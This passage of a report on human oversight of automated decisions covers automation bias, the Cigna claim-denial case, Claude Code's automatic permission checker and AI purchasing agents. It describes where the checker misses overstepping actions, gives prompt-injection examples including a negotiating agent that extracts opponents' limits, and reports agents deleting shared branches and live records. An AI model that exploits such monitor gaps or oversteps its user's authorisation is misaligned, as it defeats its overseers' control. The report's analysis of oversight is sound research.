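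In a larger study from the Wharton business school, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people, over three experiments, reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. Rewards for correct answers and immediate feedback improved the results, but accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* cites the study as a warning to the Pentagon, which is introducing chatbots quickly and has done little to monitor their effects on users.

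None of these participants checked an agent's proposed actions as a job. The puzzle-solvers had no duty to find the chatbot's mistakes, and a professional reviewer might try harder. But the researchers exposed participants to far more errors than a good agent would make, which gave them more chances to become suspicious.

### Information the machine has selected

Reviewers often judge an agent's proposal from a summary that the agent wrote. Even if the summary is accurate and the reviewer reads it carefully, it may omit a fact that would have changed the decision.

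In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026), at Princeton, tested the effect of selected evidence. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with an AI system supplying examples. Chatbots tend to supply examples that fit what the user already believes. If someone suspects that the rule is "even numbers" and the real rule is "rising numbers", then 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12 fit both, and more examples like these will never expose the mistake. Participants given random examples that fitted the real rule discovered it about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. In a passage that Washington Technology quotes, Batista and Griffiths write that the chatbot's answers had the effect of "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

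Bainbridge found a similar problem in alarm systems. Engineers install alarms because people cannot watch for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. A reviewer who reads only what the agent has flagged depends on the agent in the same way. Reading the original records would solve this, but organisations usually introduce summaries to save the time that takes.

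### Loss of skill

Even with all the records, a reviewer needs the skill to interpret them. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who spends years monitoring an automatic process becomes inexperienced, and then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is unusually difficult. She thought the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

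Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the fall appeared within months.

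Programmers who now read mostly agent-written code could lose skill in the same way, and newcomers may never develop it. The company would still list the same number of qualified reviewers.

### Targets for speed and the Cigna case

Reviewers may also hurry because their employer measures how much they get through. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers with more decisions than they can handle to approve them in bundles, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. They say that approving decisions in bundles leaves a person in the loop only in name. They are making an argument about future wars, not reporting an experiment, though they quote an Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target.

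ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors employed by the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compared each treatment with a list of the conditions for which the company accepted it, and sent claims that did not match to a company doctor for rejection. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

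Each month, Cigna sent these doctors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she could have spent about 9.5 seconds on each.

A denial that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx made denials cheap, and patients lost the protection that the cost of a proper review had given them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, and Cigna went ahead. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial.

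Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, was one of those who appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. A second company doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

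Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It later said in a published defence that the system automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked, that its denials made up less than 1 per cent of all claims, and that it only matched codes and used no AI. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said that PxDx covered about 50 common, low-cost services and sent a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time. That limit is consistent with the former doctor's account of approving 50 in ten seconds.

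In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. They said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. If the policy is sound and the codes are correct, a doctor may need only seconds to confirm a mismatch. But then whoever wrote the list has made the medical decision, and the doctor's signature adds little. In van Terheyden's case, the reviewer who read the file changed the outcome.

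Patients sued Cigna in 2023 over denied claims. Their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors operated the system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals, who could hardly oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds.

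At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, who had not received the letter that Cigna sends with such denials. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle, since patients can rarely prove that an algorithm handled their claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

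ProPublica's report also led to inquiries in Congress. HealthLeaders reported that a House committee was investigating Cigna and that a Senate subcommittee was examining the use of algorithms to deny claims in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. According to ProPublica, the House committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Advance authorisation is a different process from PxDx, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not mean that 80 per cent of all denials were wrong. California later passed a law that bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a qualified professional to decide. The law took effect in January 2025, but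 the state already had much the same requirement when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches.

### Blame and legitimacy

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing controls or the automation that had left them unprepared.

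In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee who was supposed to supervise it was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had asked one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, a task Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier.

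The person closest to a decision does not always get the blame. The patients in California sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed the letters, though ProPublica published some of the doctors' names.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, for the reasons the experiments have shown. He therefore warns that officials who believe human oversight will catch an algorithm's mistakes may approve one they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or unfair. The agency and the supplier can then blame the person overseeing the algorithm when it fails.

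Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this evidence before the agency went ahead. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, shares Green's worry when it comes to military AI, writing that a person in the loop can create "a false sense of security". But she expects armed forces to handle the problem better than most organisations, because they can test equipment, train its users and discipline them.

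The Cigna case shows the false legitimacy Green describes, because a doctor's signature made a computer's match look like a medical judgment. But the case also complicates his argument, because Cigna's plans promised a doctor's decision and the patients could therefore argue that Cigna had broken them. Without that promise, their case would have been weaker. A requirement for human review can therefore be useful even when the review is poor, provided that someone outside the organisation can find out how the review works and enforce the promise.

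### When review does improve decisions

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination beat both when the people alone were better than the AI at the task, and tended to fall short when the AI was better. Reviewers of a very capable agent should therefore expect to make some of its decisions worse. Review may still be worthwhile if it causes many small delays but prevents a few disasters, a trade-off that an average over all decisions would not capture.

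Kahn gives an example from flying in which the human should not interfere. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

Reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where software gave each call a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The call workers did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could consult the families' records, so they were not relying on the score alone. Cigna's doctors could have opened the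 patients' files, but the process gave them no reason to.

Making people think before they see the machine's answer also helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI system's advice on meals, some of it wrong. Those who had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed bad advice less often than those who simply received it with an explanation. They still followed bad advice too often, and participants rated the designs that helped them most lowest. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking employees which they prefer may well pick the least effective one.

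To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. A software company could likewise have its reviewers write some code without an agent every week. They would need more of this practice as the agent improved, because they would have fewer failures to learn from. Bainbridge thought it was perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

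## Coding agents: from approving each action to automatic checks

Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and the makers of coding agents can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions. The most complete published record covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most of the figures come from its maker, the AI company Anthropic.

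Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes two ways of avoiding them. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its commands can do little damage, but they then had to configure every new capability it needed. They could also turn the prompts off with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which put nothing in their place.

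### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

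These two trends are compatible. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of turns, whoever is using it. A newcomer who refuses the bad command at the prompt in half of those turns has to interrupt only in the other half, or 5 per cent of all turns. An experienced user who sees no prompts has to interrupt every time the agent goes wrong, or in 10 per cent of turns. The experienced user interrupts twice as often, although both are equally watchful, because they monitor the agent as it works instead of approving each action first.

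The rise in interruptions may well show that experienced users actively monitor the agent, as Anthropic suggests, but the reasons for interrupting have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Interruptions may also rise because experienced users set harder tasks, which need more correction. Interrupting the agent also does not undo commands it has already run.

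The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns also rose from about 25 minutes to about 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wanted regulators to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so this advice serves its interests, but its later figures on permission prompts give the advice some support.

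### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, but when Claude Code presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A plan lets them consider a whole approach, whereas a prompt interrupts their work over a single command. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, though, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

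Many users had also written allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain types of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules permitted any shell command. Far more permitted any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user who writes such a rule to avoid approving the same test fifty times can therefore let Claude Code do almost anything the computer can do.

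A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure counts only the prompts that people saw, so it overstates human review in these sessions.

### The experiment with planted commands

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

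The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
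| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the checker, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, only six more than the checker alone. Keeping the old prompts as a backup to the checker would therefore have achieved very little.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's refusal rate did not change. The testers' decline fits the research on repeated alerts, but fatigue cannot fully explain why they approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even near the start.

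A checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the false-alarm rate matters too. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the checker blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions.

The results may not fully apply to ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects. People may read a prompt more carefully when their own database is at risk than when they can assume that nothing in a test environment matters. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have encouraged them to take care. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real agent's mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed about nine (17 per cent).

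Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11 per cent of commands that the checker let through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool might steal the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of the checker could prevent this, because the command looks like ordinary preparation.

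### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic checker in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Agents caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic checker.

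These percentages cover only the sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, and Anthropic does not say what share of each kind it flagged. They therefore do not show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so the checker would have the slightly worse record.

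Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. Some harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that a broad allow-rule let through without a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

### How the automatic checker works

Anthropic calls the arrangement "auto mode". Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, and generally lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the checker.

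In the original design, the checker first gave a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flagged an action, it then reasoned through the decision in a second check. The second check reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of real overstepping actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

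The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the checker to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach the checker directly. A separate program scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent. Limiting the checker's input avoids a weakness of human reviewers who rely on the agent's own summary, but it also removes context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the checker may be unable to determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

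Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on what the user has authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic wants the checker to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. When the checker misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but treated something the user said as giving more permission than it did. An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant.

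If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At first, an unattended run ended at this point because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still does not run.

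Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the checker will enforce them. But Claude Code shortens the record of a long conversation to save space, and a limit can disappear with the message that contained it. The documentation recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described these questions as an important form of oversight, and found that the agent asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user who switches to auto mode may therefore lose some of these questions as well as the permission prompts.

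### How the checker became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview, at first for Team plan customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In June it extended the option to customers who use its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt to switch. Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to consider the change. In September, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the Enterprise default.

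That changed on 28 September, when interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, began to start in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has chosen another mode, according to the program's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). A day later, Anthropic extended the default to some unattended runs, but it reversed this on 16 October. Unattended runs with no chosen mode now start in manual mode, which blocks any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for something to approve it. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers, and promised to email enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

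Enterprises that run an up-to-date version of Claude Code and haven't changed the setting now get the automatic checker. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Other administrators can make manual approval the starting mode, but employees can switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it. Administrators can also keep auto mode and require human approval before the agent sends code to a shared repository.

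The checker's rules can also change. Anthropic's account of the original design lists sending code straight to a project's main branch among the actions to block. According to the current documentation, the checker allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working, as long as the code breaks no other rule. The repository may have its own protections, but a team that relied on the checker to block this would need to notice the change and add its own rule.

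### Better review and less human control

Whether auto mode improves review depends on how the user worked before. It catches dangerous commands much better than users who approve everything, and it provides a check for users who had switched off all checks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and had begun to bypass them, and the checker has since blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. However, Anthropic itself called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

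Catching dangerous commands is only part of human control. A user may also refuse a harmless command because the agent has misunderstood the purpose of the work, or may learn how the new code works from the approval prompts. In auto mode, a user is on the loop only while watching the agent and is otherwise out of the loop, for example when asleep.

The user can lose this control even if the checker makes fewer mistakes. An organisation can keep some control by deciding what the checker must block, reviewing what it allowed, and making sure somebody can stop the agent. Claude Code lets customers change many of the rules, but those who accept the defaults leave most of these choices to Anthropic.

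A better checker may also encourage people to use agents more. In the experiment, the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the checker. If the same rates held in ordinary work and someone replaced one manually approved agent with eight automatically checked ones, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this growth. It promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for hours, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Keen users may be more likely to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic's commercial interest makes independent tests on customers' own projects more valuable, though it does not invalidate the company's safety results.

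### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, called Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded.

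Even without a checker, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded. That left auto mode with almost nothing to stop, so the result does not show that Anthropic has the better checker. Without Auto-review, 19.03 per cent of attacks on the OpenAI model succeeded, so Auto-review was associated with a reduction of about 70 per cent. The test used versions available in July and a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

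### Human review of the finished code

People can still review an agent's code after it is written, even if they did not approve the commands along the way. At Nuro, which uses auto mode, agents work overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. But He and colleagues' study of 802 developers shows that human review can be lost at this stage too.

As developers' output doubled and the number of active developers grew, the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

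Human review work increased even though the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed roughly 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the later 310, more than twice as many. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

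When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, and allowed for their size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion. The company avoided a growing review queue mainly by having work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

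He and colleagues found that the rate of reversed changes held steady and that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear, which people may now notice later because they read a smaller share of the changes.

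The same trend appears in the open-source projects examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, where human comments per thousand lines fell for changes with and without signs of AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, only 1 per cent of respondents had never used AI for review, but the results did not support the idea that it removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of changes.

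By default, Claude Code's checker blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. This protects the last human review only where a company still requires one. If the company's own system approves changes automatically, as it did in the study, a change can reach the finished product without anyone reading the code.

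## Purchasing and contracting by AI agents

A company can usually undo a bad code change by itself, but to get out of a bad purchase it needs a cancellation clause, a cooperative seller or a court. Companies have therefore long divided buying between several people, so that the person who requests a purchase does not also approve the spending and pay the bill. AI agents now work at every stage of this process, and at some stages no person has to act.

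### From need to renewal

Procurify, which sells purchasing software to medium-sized companies, has an agent that takes employees through a purchase request and checks it against company policy, according to PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026). The employee still decides to make the request, whereas an agent building a website may identify the need for a purchase itself, for instance when it finds that the login page requires a sign-in service.

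Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president who runs the software shop AWS Marketplace, told Shao that buyers now describe what they want to build instead of searching with keywords, and an agent expands the description into a long list of requirements. A person usually chooses from the results, but the requirements may already have determined the choice. For example, if the agent adds that a supplier must have ten years of experience, it excludes younger companies before anyone compares prices.

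The company then has to check the supplier. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39 per cent of business software buyers said IT security reviews caused the most delay after they had chosen a supplier. Such a review typically takes eight to ten weeks, according to Julia Chen, another Amazon vice president, in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026). Markowitz, the head of Drata, says an agent can do the work in minutes. For each requirement, the agent quotes the passage in the supplier's documents that supports its conclusion. A reviewer can check a quotation more easily than a summary, but cannot tell from it whether the agent left out a contradictory passage. Someone at the company still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

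For small, standardised deals, an agent may also negotiate the price and terms within limits set by staff. Companies differ most in how they handle approval. Since December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has let administrators require a purchase order before anyone subscribes to a product (AWS, 2025). But the finance and legal staff who approve software often had no AWS account, Chen said, so they waited for access or let the technical team approve on their behalf. Customers can now buy some products and set buying policies without an AWS account. This could return decisions to finance and legal staff, although the same policies also determine which purchases nobody reviews.

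After the purchase, Procurify's software matches the invoice with the company's records. This preserves the old separation between ordering and paying only if someone investigates the mismatches.

Finally, automatic renewal can take a contract past an approval threshold without human review. AWS introduced automatic renewal for individually negotiated contracts in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). The seller can offer to renew at the same price, with a fixed change, or with a change within a set range, and the buyer opts in or out when accepting the original offer. Suppose a company pays $900,000 a year, accepts increases of up to 10 per cent, and requires a director to approve new contracts of $1 million or more. Two renewals at the maximum increase bring the annual price to $1,089,000, but the director's approval isn't required if the rule covers only new contracts.

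### How Amazon widened agents' authority

Amazon gradually extended what agents could do. In November 2025, AWS introduced "agent mode", which recommended products, compared them and drafted a purchasing proposal that the customer's staff could approve (AWS, 2025). In May 2026, it released an interface that let customers' own software accept offers and manage agreements (AWS, 2026). Days later, it described a preview of a payment service, built with Coinbase and Stripe, that let an agent pay for data, web content or other agents' services (AWS, 2026). The customer sets a spending limit for each session, and the agent can pay up to that limit without asking for approval.

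The November 2026 launch brought these functions together. Companies can give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. In agent mode, a checkout assistant guides the buyer through the order and asks a person to confirm it. Developers can also connect their own agents to the payment service, and these can buy selected products without that confirmation. Charges appear on the customer's existing Amazon bill and are subject to the customer's existing budgets and controls. Sellers must register and go through Amazon's usual review before agents can buy from them.

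Yanchyshyn would let agents make more than small purchases. He told Shao that if a company is comfortable with a category of products, it should let agents buy in that category "100% independently", because "the most important thing right now in this climate is speed". He said that AI tools change from week to week and people cannot wait three months for the latest one.

This is a good argument for letting an agent start a free trial. It is less convincing as an argument against approval in general, because approval takes little of the three months. Yanchyshyn attributes the delay to security reviews, legal checks and budget decisions. A company that drops only the manager's confirmation may save an afternoon. To save three months, it has to shorten or skip the other checks. If agents can do those checks in minutes, the company could keep a person's approval at the end and still buy much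 faster.

Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at the compliance company Vanta, expects agents to take over more small, frequent purchases completely. For deals of seven, eight or nine figures, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop". But a company could spend $50 million a year on software through 250 mid-sized contracts of $200,000 each, and none would be large enough for that prediction to cover. Fitzgerald is also predicting what companies will choose to do, and Amazon's system does not require them to keep a human in the loop.

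### Negotiation by software

Large retailers let software negotiate contracts before language models became common. Walmart, an early customer of Pactum, tried the company's negotiating chatbot on small suppliers in Canada that provided goods and services for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart's buyers had not considered these suppliers worth their time and had offered them standard terms.

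According to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), Walmart invited 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, which reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. An agreement took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent of the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. ASCM's *AI powers procurement at Walmart* reports the 64 per cent as a share of participating suppliers, which would mean fewer than 64 agreements if some invited suppliers did not take part.

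On a $50,000 contract, a saving of 1.5 per cent is $750, which would not pay for much of a human negotiator's time. Nobody had been negotiating these contracts, so the pilot replaced very little human review. Walmart later extended the system to medium-sized suppliers, transport rates and some goods for resale. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports average savings of 7 to 10 per cent after the expansion. These results come from companies that chose to automate, with no matched group of suppliers who dealt with a person for comparison. They also measure Walmart's gains, not its suppliers', although 83 per cent of surveyed suppliers liked being able to make a counteroffer.

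Before a negotiation starts, Walmart's managers and buyers choose the suppliers and decide which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The buyer then "steps out of the process" and leaves each contract to a chatbot. The software of that period followed fixed rules, so it could offer only concessions that people had allowed.

Walmart also required its buyers to consider automating every negotiation, including through electronic auctions, and to document their reasons if they opted out. Buyers can still negotiate in person, but they must do extra paperwork, like the reviewers who must file a report each time they overrule a machine.

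*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three stages of adoption. In the first, software drafts contracts and flags risks but sends nothing to the other side. In the second, it negotiates within limits while a person makes the critical decisions, as at the shipping company Maersk, where an expert approves the final agreement. In the third, it completes the deal. Walmart had reached this stage for restocking terms on some frequently bought, low-margin items, and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices used software that could mark up confidentiality agreements by itself.

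By July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale and agreeing binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). People may still have approved the contracts, as they did at Maersk a year earlier. Pactum tells customers they can set different limits for each region, category or business unit, and that anything outside the limits goes to their staff.

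Suppliers are starting to use agents too, and these could get a buying agent to reveal the most its company will pay. PYMNTS describes an MIT-led competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm, friendly agents did better than ruthless ones, whose opponents often walked away. But one successful agent used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. If a buying agent has been given a limit of $50 and the seller's agent extracts it, the price will probably be $50. The company would stay within its budget but lose the chance of a better deal. It could avoid this by withholding the limit from the agent and having a separate program reject any higher price.

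### What a signed payment mandate proves

Online payment systems are generally designed for a person to press "buy". When an agent pays, the seller and the bank need other evidence that the customer agreed. In September 2025 Google published an open standard for providing this evidence, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with the support of more than 60 companies. It relies on "mandates", digital documents that are cryptographically signed so that any change to the text can be detected.

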